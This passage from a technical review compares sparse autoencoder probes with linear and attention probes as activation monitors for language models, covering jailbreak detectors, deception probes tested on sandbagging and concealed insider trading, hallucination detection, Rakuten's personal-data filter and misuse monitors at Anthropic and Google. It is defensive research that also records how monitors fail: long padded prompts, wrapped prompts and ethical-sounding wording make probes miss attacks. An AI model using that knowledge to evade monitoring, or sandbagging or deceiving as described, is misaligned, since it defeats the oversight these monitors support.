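Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector q determines each token's weight, and v is used to predict the property from each token's activation. Once the ordinary toolkit included this probe, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent. Gallifant and colleagues also reported an SAE advantage on safety-related data, after converting each latent's value to on or off, but they too compared SAE probes with probes that used a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the conversion, it made SAE probes worse.

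Both an SAE and an ordinary linear probe helped researchers find labelling errors in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE latent was active on many plainly ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labelled grammatical, such as "He will can go". In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three large language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Finding these errors had seemed to be an advantage of SAEs, but the researchers later found the same kind of error by reading the sentences that the probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical.

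The single latent kept one advantage over the linear probe. On the sentences with wrong labels, it agreed with the corrected labels more often, although the two were about equally accurate on the corrected data as a whole. This is probably because a linear probe can use its thousands of weights to fit wrong labels, whereas the latent was not trained on them. An auditor can also use the latents to see several separate patterns in a dataset, which a linear probe combines into one score. Both points strengthen the case for using an existing SAE to check training data.

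### Jailbreak detection

*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) introduced SAEGuardBench, a benchmark that compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models. Classifiers on raw activations had a higher AUROC than classifiers on SAE latents for every model.

| Model | Raw activations | SAE latents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | 0.237 |
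| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | 0.391 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.051 |

The gap persisted at other layers, with larger dictionaries and with nonlinear classifiers. Rahman attributes the gap to training for reconstruction, which favours high-variance directions, even though a low-variance direction can still separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. One safety-related direction accounted for 13 per cent of the variance in the SAE's reconstructions and 58 per cent of the variance in what the SAE left out. Classifiers that used both the latents and the raw activation reached 88 to 106 per cent of the raw probe's performance, so the latents added little to the raw activation.

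The result agrees in direction with Google DeepMind's, but the sizes of the gaps are less reliable. An AUROC of 0.477 is slightly worse than guessing, which suggests the SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, or the method of reading it, was poorly suited to the task. On the largest model, the gap was about as large as the loss Google DeepMind measured on out-of-distribution prompts.

Many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in other text. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how wrapping changes latents, using 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs for eight models. In all 27 SAEs, adding irrelevant context or a format wrapper changed the latents more than small edits to the wording did. Mei and Ma then trained safety classifiers on latents and froze them. The classifiers repeatedly misjudged some wrapped prompts that they had judged correctly in plain form. Raw activations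 also change when someone wraps a prompt, so this doesn't show that a linear probe would be more robust. Using latents does give an auditor a short list of inputs to inspect, because the change in a linear classifier's score is the sum of its inputs' contributions, and 20 latents carried 43 per cent of the total in Gemma 3 4B and 56 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

Rahman proposes a system, InterpGuard, that uses each method for what it does best. A linear probe flags prompts, and an SAE then lists the most active latents in the flagged ones. The probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets kept out of training, and 98 per cent of harmful prompts had a safety-related latent among their ten most active. That percentage is useful only if such latents are much rarer in harmless prompts that the probe flags by mistake. Running the SAE only on flagged prompts saves compute, but the system still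 needs a trained SAE.

### Deception probes

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the best-known deception probes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe with the paired honest and dishonest instructions described earlier, then tested it on situations in which the model deceived without being instructed to. These included concealing insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a safety test. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets of this kind. Training on statements about subjects such as whales generalised to lies about share trading better than many researchers expected.

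Later tests were less encouraging. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested a probe on Gemma 2 9B using Apollo's original pair of instructions, and the average AUROC across ten deception datasets was only 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model was explicitly told to lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging. It was 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to deny facts it knew, so the probe tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about faults in the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged harmless fiction, a weakness that Parrack and colleagues had already found in probes of this type.

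The activations did contain the necessary information, since probes trained directly on each dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The researchers varied the training settings across 2,000 probes to see which mattered. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5 per cent. The researchers therefore wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, evasion and lying under pressure. Using the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they picked each one after seeing its score on that dataset. A single probe chosen on separate data reached 0.721. In a fairer test on artificial data, where the kind of deception was known beforehand, the matching probe did better than the general one in 12 of 16 cases. An auditor may therefore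 have to specify the kind of deception before a probe works well.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on Apollo's role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other Apollo datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 on one insider-trading set, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. To test whether the probe had used the wrong directions, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components and looked for a small subset of them that would transfer.

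In one version, Yoo and Skapars used labels from the new dataset to choose the components, which shows roughly how much improvement is possible. In the other, a language model read the training examples at both extremes of each component, described how they differed and rated how well that difference would carry over to other settings. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the highest rating twice and retrained the probe on the role-playing data.

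| Test set | Original probe | Components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, harder set | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Selecting inputs by their descriptions had done little for SAE probes, but in this experiment it worked at least partly with principal components, which can be calculated from the training activations without an SAE dictionary. The experiment covered only one model and one training set, and the gain on sandbagging was small.

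Tests of generalisation can mislead. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history in a small Qwen model. But all the examples shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

An SAE can also help to check a probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B and ranked SAE latents by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, then by how strongly the model's "True" or "False" answer depended on them. Only about 12 per cent of the top latents appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared latents changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with about 6 per cent for latents that ranked high only for the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. Much of what the probe detected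 therefore had little effect on the answer. In one test, removing the shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, whatever the facts were, so these latents did not simply control whether the model answered honestly. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) similarly found that directions useful for detecting deception can differ from those that control it.

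### Steering with latents

An auditor may want to change a model's behaviour as well as detect it, for example to test whether a suspected concept causes a bad reply. The auditor can use a latent's direction in an SAE's dictionary as a steering vector or, without an SAE, the difference between two average activations, as in the simpler kind of linear probe.

Wu and colleagues concluded in *AxBench* (2025) that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering. A 2026 reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, disputes this. Both could be right if the result depends on how researchers choose the latents, and other work suggests that this choice matters a great deal. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 latents most closely aligned with their truth probe, 6.1 per cent of answers changed. When they instead removed 16 latents chosen by both alignment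 and activity, 17.6 per cent changed.

Steering with a latent can work even when the latent doesn't represent the intended concept. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that steering with selected latents helps a model resist jailbreaks, including kinds that weren't used to select the latents. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) repeated the selection on the same model and SAE and found that 21 of the 25 selected latents appeared to respond to a token's position and only four to the content of the text. Steering with the 21 positional latents greatly improved resistance to new jailbreaks, while steering with the other four barely changed it. The defence therefore didn't come from finding the concept of a harmful request, and nobody yet knows why it works.

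### New combinations of concepts

A classifier trained on every concept in a prompt may still fail if its training data never combined them. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that superposition makes this failure likely for linear probes, because a weighted sum cannot always separate the concepts. They calculate that if 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000 dimensions, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one.

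The three directions used earlier to explain SAEs, 120 degrees apart in a plane, show the problem. Suppose a probe must detect when concept 1's strength exceeds 0.5, and in the training data concept 2 always appears together with either concept 1 or concept 3. The rule x + y/√3 > 0.5 then classifies every training activation (x, y) correctly. If concepts 1 and 2 have strengths 0.8 and 0.6, the activation is (0.5, 0.52) and the score is 0.8, the exact strength of concept 1. If only concepts 2 and 3 are active, the score is never above zero. But if concepts 1 and 3 appear together for the first time, with strengths 0.8 and 0.6, the activation is (0.5, −0.52) and the score falls to 0.2, so the probe misses concept 1. A method given the three directions, and the fact that at most two concepts are active, could still recover both strengths exactly.

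An SAE is nonlinear, so in principle it should be able to do this. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts, withholding some combinations from training. When they supplied the true directions and solved for the active concepts separately for each activation, accuracy on new combinations was about 97 per cent regardless of the number of concepts. With up to 500 concepts, a classical algorithm that had to learn the directions first reached 92 per cent, against 83 per cent for a linear probe. With more concepts, it did worse than the probe. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did not consistently beat the linear probe at any number of concepts.

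Barin-Pacela and colleagues changed their explanation between versions of the paper. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they blame the SAE's encoder, which has to find the active latents in a single step, and say that a slower search improves results even with the SAE's own dictionary. In the later, corrected text, they report that a slower search does not close the gap, because many of the dictionary's directions are wrong. The second explanation is less favourable to existing SAEs, since an auditor could replace the encoder cheaply but a new dictionary would cost more.

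With real activations, the researchers could test only familiar kinds of data, because no public natural-text benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8 per cent for the classical algorithm, 95.6 per cent for the linear probe and 94.6 per cent for the SAE. Nobody has yet measured how often safety probes fail on new combinations in practice. Jailbreaks that put a familiar request in an unfamiliar setting would be an obvious test.

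### Hallucination and answerability

Both methods fail to detect some properties once the data change. One such property is hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported as if it were fact. Probes can score very well on familiar data. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the best probe had an AUROC at least 0.367 higher than methods that compare several replies to the same question, in all 12 pairings of a model and a dataset. Small neural networks did hardly better than linear probes.

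Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, show how such a score can arise without any real ability to detect hallucination. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions, write summaries or turn structured data into prose. Human annotators had found hallucinations in 86 per cent of Llama 2 7B's replies to the structured-data task, but in only about half of its other replies. Flagging every reply to that task and no others, regardless of content, gives an AUROC of 0.71. A probe can easily learn this rule because the task's prompts contain data in a distinctive format, which a linear probe detected perfectly.

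| Classifier for Llama 2 7B | Trained and tested on RAGTruth | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAE classifier | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Rule based on the type of task | 0.71 | not applicable |

On SQuAD, a separate question-answering dataset, both classifiers performed close to chance. Even within RAGTruth, the linear probe's AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.69 when the researchers scored each type of task separately. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend detecting narrower, better-defined kinds of hallucination, much as the work on deception recommends naming a particular kind of lie. Changing the probe's input may also help. In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) remove the part of an answer's representation that lies along the question's and train a probe on the rest. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, this transferred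 up to 21 per cent better than the best previous method that reads a model's internals.

Results are less one-sided for answerability, meaning whether a model has enough information to answer a question. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on SQuAD using activations from Gemma 2. On SQuAD questions, linear probes were about 90 per cent accurate and the best single sparse autoencoder latents about 80 per cent. On other datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely. The probe and several latents did well on equations with missing values. A few latents matched the probe on another set of reading questions, and some beat it on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it was no better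 than using the best single latent.

Heindrich and colleagues also found that the SAE contained good latents for some of the datasets on which the chosen latents had failed. The usual search missed them because it ranked latents by their performance on SQuAD. The researchers needed labelled examples from the new datasets to find these latents, and an auditor who has such examples can also use them to retrain a linear probe.

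## Rakuten's personal-data filter, where sparse autoencoders did better

Retraining a linear probe for new data requires labelled examples of that data, which an organisation may have good reason not to use. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove personal information from messages to its AI agent before they reached outside model providers. It did not want to train a detector on its customers' real names and addresses, so it trained on synthetic messages and needed the detector to work on real ones. Under these conditions, SAE probes did better than probes on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. The main account is *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which the interpretability company Goodfire wrote with Rakuten staff.

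### The task and the competing detectors

The detector had to label every token in English and Japanese messages as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these, so that Rakuten could remove exactly the personal details. The team judged detectors mainly by recall, the share of personal details a detector finds, because missing an address leaks it, while a false alarm only removes harmless words.

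Goodfire ran a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a "sidecar" alongside the model that answers Rakuten's users. It fed the sidecar the messages in pieces of up to 128 tokens and read the sidecar's residual stream after layer 12, rather than the main model's activations. It trained an SAE on that layer using English and Japanese web text. The SAE had 32,768 latents, eight for each of the activation's 4,096 numbers. This works because personal information is a property of the text, which a second model can recognise as well as the first. A sidecar cannot reveal what the main model computes, so the result applies to monitoring text and is little evidence about detecting a model's hidden intentions.

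Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on both latents and raw activations. The last two methods combine many decision trees. Random forests worked best on latents and XGBoost on raw activations, so the published comparison is between tree-based classifiers and doesn't show how a plain linear probe did on real messages. Goodfire also trained attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, on both inputs. For comparison, it fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to find personal information directly in the text.

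### The scores

Goodfire tested the detectors on synthetic messages like the training data, on a mixture that included synthetic messages formatted more like Rakuten's real ones, and on real messages. The real messages varied more in format and length, and contained a different mix of personal details.

A detail could count as found in two ways. An exact match required the detector to mark precisely the right tokens, and a partial match required it to mark at least half of them as personal information of any type. If an address has ten tokens and the detector marks six, it scores a partial match but leaves four tokens in the message.

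| Detector | Input | Recall on real messages, compared with the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | raw activations | clearly lower |
| Attention probes | raw activations or latents | lower, by a smaller margin |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | text | equal on exact matches, higher on partial matches |

The SAE probe's main advantage over the activation probe was that its recall fell much less from synthetic to real messages. But DeBERTa, a much smaller model, did at least as well, and Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is better in some settings. It argues for probes because an operator who already runs a sidecar can add a detector for another property at almost no cost and without affecting the existing ones, though this is also true of activation probes. Goodfire also wrote that the latents in its SAE probe were very interpretable, which would help in spotting spurious correlations, but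 it did not publish those results.

Goodfire also compared its SAE probe with language-model judges, which are general-purpose models prompted to find the personal information. At comparable accuracy, the probe cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1. The saving comes from reading a small model's activations instead of paying a larger model to write an answer. Goodfire states that it applies to both kinds of probe, so it is not evidence for SAEs.

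A prompted Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 51 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the SAE probe on the same model. The model's activations therefore contain information that a simple prompt does not elicit. The gap also reflects the probe's training for this task, which the prompted model did not have.

### Goodfire's interest in the result and the baselines it ran

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, developed the filter on Ember, its commercial platform, and advertises the project in a customer story, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*. The same page lists Anthropic among Goodfire's investors and gives the saving as 15- to 500-fold instead of 10- to 500-fold. Goodfire benefits from a published success for SAEs, and no outside group can repeat the test without Rakuten's private messages.

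Goodfire has nevertheless been open about results that don't favour its product. Its head of product, Myra Deng, said in a 2026 Latent Space interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, that probes on raw activations had done better than SAE probes "in many cases" at detecting properties such as hallucination, harmful intent and personal information. She attributed SAEs' advantage at Rakuten largely to noisy data, and said they had shown no such advantage where Goodfire had good datasets. Her colleague Mark Bissell added that supervised probes are often better for a behaviour someone has set out to remove.

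The baselines were better chosen than in most earlier work that favoured SAEs. They included an attention probe and a fine-tuned model, the two alternatives most likely to remove an SAE's advantage. They did not include a fine-tuned Llama itself or simple pattern-matching rules, which might catch many email addresses and phone numbers because their formats are regular.

Cheaper specialised models have since appeared. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model for this task that uses only 50 million parameters per token. OpenAI reported an F1 score of 96 per cent on a public benchmark, which isn't comparable with Goodfire's score because the data differ. OpenAI (2026) warns that performance may drop on non-English text and non-Latin scripts, so Rakuten would have to test the model on Japanese before relying on it.

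### Why synthetic training data might favour latents

Customer messages invented by a language model have their own regularities, such as tidy formatting or a narrow range of names. A probe on raw activations can use any direction that separates the classes in those messages, including directions that reflect only these regularities. An SAE's dictionary is fixed before probe training begins, and Goodfire's came from ordinary web text, so a classifier built on its latents should have fewer ways to fit the regularities of invented messages.

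For a similar reason, Google DeepMind's team had expected SAE probes to generalise better, but they generalised worse in its harmful-intent test. Goodfire suggests four differences that might explain the conflicting results.

First, the change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier tests, but nobody has measured them on a common scale.

Goodfire's dictionary also had only eight latents for each number in the activation, while earlier studies mostly used 32. A larger dictionary tends to split one concept among several latents, and a probe with little training data may pick up only some of them. Goodfire's separate SAE for Japanese had 32 latents per number, and probes on it still beat activation probes. But that test used data like the training data, so it doesn't show whether a smaller dictionary transfers better.

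Rakuten's filter also had to classify individual tokens, whereas Google DeepMind and Kantamneni and colleagues had classified whole texts. Doing so does not in itself seem to require an SAE. *Speculative Probing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted synthetic personal information into half of a set of long documents. A small neural network that read one pooled vector per document identified the altered documents with 72 per cent accuracy, while a probe that examined each position in the raw activations was 100 per cent accurate. The test set had only 100 documents, and the probe did not have to mark the exact words. Still, the result suggests that the hard part at Rakuten was the change to real data.

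The last difference is that Rakuten's data includes Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. On data like the training data, Goodfire's SAE probes beat activation probes in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting, but not in English alone. The Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so the comparison between languages is imperfect. The results also don't show that latents carry over from one language to another, because Rakuten's training data included both.

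Goodfire tested the effect of wrong labels by corrupting between 1 and 50 per cent of them. SAE probes generally held up better than probes on raw activations, even in English, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had found no average gain from SAEs when they flipped labels. Two aspects of Goodfire's test may have helped the SAE probes. Goodfire mislabelled one type of personal information as another, such as a name as an address, but never as harmless. Nearly all the classifiers were also random forests, which split the data on one input at a time and so suit SAE latents better than raw activations.

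The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference led to the conflicting results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes the same point about other conflicting results on SAE classifiers. Researchers would have to match the model, data, selection of latents and classifier to explain such a conflict.

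### Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 report by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, found a small advantage for SAE probes on biological weapons. These researchers too had trained their classifiers on synthetic prompts, some harmful and some harmless. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, with a million-latent SAE for the latter, and added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

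The SAE's advantage depended on how the researchers reduced each latent's values across a prompt to a single number. Suppose a latent for dangerous pathogens has the values 0, 4, 0 and 0 on a prompt's four tokens. A classifier that reads only the last token gets 0 and misses the pathogen, while one that takes the maximum over the prompt gets 4. With the maximum, SAE probes did slightly better than probes on raw activations on every synthetic dataset. But the maximum also gave the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and Bricken and colleagues suspected that this made overfitting easier.

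On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better. This test was the study's closest match to Rakuten's move from synthetic to real data, and it gave the opposite result. The SAE probe did clearly better on synthetic prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90.

The study also shows that a classifier built on an SAE can still learn the quirks of synthetic data. A latent that responded to instructions about academic formatting was one of the strongest signals for "harmless", because most synthetic prompts with such instructions happened to be harmless. The raw-activation classifier relied on the same pattern. The SAE made the flaw easy to find, much as another SAE later did with Google DeepMind's question marks. When the researchers removed the latent and retrained the classifier,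 its performance fell on most synthetic sets but stayed the same on the human-written prompts.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, replicated the basic finding at OpenAI with a version of ChatGPT-4o. SAE probes that used each latent's maximum generally detected harassment, violence and wrong answers better than probes that used the last token's raw activation. With few training examples, these SAE probes did worse on film reviews, where the last token probably contains most of the information about sentiment. SAE probes trained on English also transferred worse to other languages than the raw-activation probes did, the reverse of Anthropic's result on translated prompts.

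They also found an alternative that needs no SAE. They ended the text with a question, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the model's last activation before it answered. This worked better than SAE probes with few examples and about as well with many, but the model had to process the text again. They also mention that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model had matched or slightly beaten their best methods, as DeBERTa did at Rakuten.

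Neither study included an attention probe on raw activations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that this baseline removed much of the SAE's gain. Goodfire included one in its Rakuten work and the SAE probe still outperformed it, so Rakuten is the stronger case for SAE probes.

### When to try an SAE probe on a known target

An SAE probe is worth trying when privacy or scarcity keeps real examples out of the training set, especially if the labels contain errors that nobody can correct. An auditor with plenty of clean, realistic labels has little reason to try one. A small model should also be able to recognise the property in text, because the auditor can then use an existing SAE for an open sidecar model, whatever model is under audit. The SAE's training data should include the languages people will write in.

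Improving the synthetic data may be a cheaper remedy, and the auditor should try it first. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on the raw activations of Gemma 3 27B using conversations that other models had written. When trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the other kinds, a probe had an AUROC of 0.98 for recognising high-stakes situations, but only 0.80 for recognising whether a reply followed the user's instructions. Probes trained on the same kinds of data as the test sets reached about 0.98 for both properties, so the activations contained the information and the lower score was due to the synthetic examples. An auditor can run the same check without any real data, by training on one kind of synthetic example and testing on the rest. If the probe does poorly on the rest, the training set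 needs more kinds of example.

An auditor needs some real, labelled cases to choose between the finished detectors, even if they can be used only for testing, as Goodfire did. The auditor should compare the SAE probe with an attention probe and a small fine-tuned classifier on those cases.

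## Probes as low-cost monitors at Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic both use probes on raw activations to watch for misuse of their deployed models. Most research tests leave out the conditions that a deployed monitor faces. It has to check every request at a cost the company can afford, and almost all requests are harmless. The few people it should stop can keep rewording their requests until one gets through.

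The main alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation. It can be accurate, but it has to process all the text again, whereas a probe reuses activations the main model has already computed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al., 2025) reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises running costs by about 25 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

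Neither company tested an SAE in its published work on these monitors, so the results don't directly compare probes with SAEs. They do show how well a supervised classifier that uses little compute can perform, which is the baseline an SAE would have to beat.

### Why a cheap monitor needs a second stage

Suppose a service receives a million prompts and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A probe detects 95 per cent of the harmful prompts and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

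| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless prompts | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, only 95 are real, less than 1 per cent. An operator who blocked every flagged prompt would block about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one. Even a probe that caught every harmful prompt would add only five real alarms. For about half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01 per cent.

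The operator can instead send the flagged prompts to a stronger classifier. If that classifier also detects 95 per cent of harmful prompts and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. The stronger classifier processes only 1 per cent of the traffic, so if using it on all traffic would add 25 per cent to running costs, using it on the flagged prompts adds about 0.25 per cent. The estimate of remaining alarms assumes that the two classifiers make independent mistakes. In practice more false alarms would remain, because the two will often flag the same harmless prompts.

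The five harmful prompts that the probe missed never reach the second classifier, so it makes sense to set the probe's threshold low and accept more false alarms at the first stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* justifies its design in the same way, because a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing but does not lead to a refusal. Attackers could also target the probe, since a harmful prompt that it misses never reaches the stronger classifier.

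### Anthropic's comparison of cheap monitors

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several ways to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts that hired attackers had used to obtain harmful replies. The researchers averaged the detection rate over false positive rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent to focus on useful thresholds, and gave the low rates as much weight as the high ones.

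They tried three linear probes. The first averaged the activations over the whole prompt, which works badly when the dangerous part is short. The second scored each token, kept a running average in which each new score counted for half, and took the highest value that average reached. If three tokens in a row score 1 and the rest score 0, the running average climbs to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the result is 0.875 however long the prompt is. A plain average over 10,000 tokens would be 0.0003. The third read the activation after an added question asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information.

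The researchers also retrained the last layers of the main model as a classifier. The classifier shares all earlier layers with the main model, so only the retrained layers add computation.

| Monitor | Extra computing, as a share of the main model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
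| Probe after an added question | 3% | about the same as the running average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | slightly better than a separate classifier costing 25% |

The costs of the two cheapest probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic does not disclose the design of its models. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve on retraining one. When a partly retrained model and a separate classifier did equally well on the test prompts, the partly retrained model fitted data like the training set less well. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that the larger model's activations generalise better to unfamiliar prompts.

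Both the running-average probe and the single retrained layer cut costs more than tenfold, without a significant loss of accuracy, when used as the first stage before a full-sized classifier. The probe was the better first stage when the system had to cost less than 5 per cent as much as the full-sized classifier. At some thresholds, the two stages together did slightly better than the full-sized classifier alone, because the probe screened out harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged.

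The researchers used prompts from attackers who had been trying to defeat other classifiers on other Claude models. Nobody had yet tried to fool these probes directly, so the study could not show how well they would resist such attempts.

### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) uses probes to detect conversations in which a model's reply could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice, whether or not the user has bad intent. The researchers trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and dialogues in which a model uses tools.

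The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the compute. But at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the best probe detected only 43 per cent of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model detected 55 per cent. In the example of a million prompts, such a probe would find 43 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

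They therefore sent the conversations about which the probe was least certain to a language model and averaged the two scores. With this method, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did as well reading 40 per cent of the conversations as it did reading all of them. The researchers counted a conversation as uncertain if the probe's score was close to the median. That rule suits their test sets, in which half of the conversations were high-stakes. If high-stakes conversations were rare, the median would fall among ordinary ones, and an operator would do better to send the language model the conversations with the highest scores.

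Single words caused some of the probe's mistakes. It flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Ethical-sounding language, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering", could make it miss a real case. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the kind of data the probe would monitor improved it significantly. With more examples, it outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B.

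### Gemini and the problem of long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work and ordinary programming. For example, a student or an attacker might ask how a past cyberattack worked.

The researchers trained their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations for 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. Real users can paste in whole code repositories, so the researchers imitated this by placing harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of harmless code. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way, and these averaged over 900,000 tokens.

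A linear probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 10 per cent of the short attacks and 88 per cent of the long ones. Its weights must add up to one, so a revealing token's share shrinks as the prompt gets longer. If one token gets 1,000 times the weight of any other, it has 91 per cent of the total weight in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.1 per cent in a prompt of 900,000.

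Kramár and colleagues tried several ways to keep a short harmful passage from being lost in the average. Their MultiMax probe uses only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns. It caught nearly all the long attacks but raised many false alarms, since a prompt with 900,000 tokens offers many chances for a stray high score. A compromise that worked better calculates a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest one, so one odd token counts for less. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 probe designs.

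| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks reworded by Gemini missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
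| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

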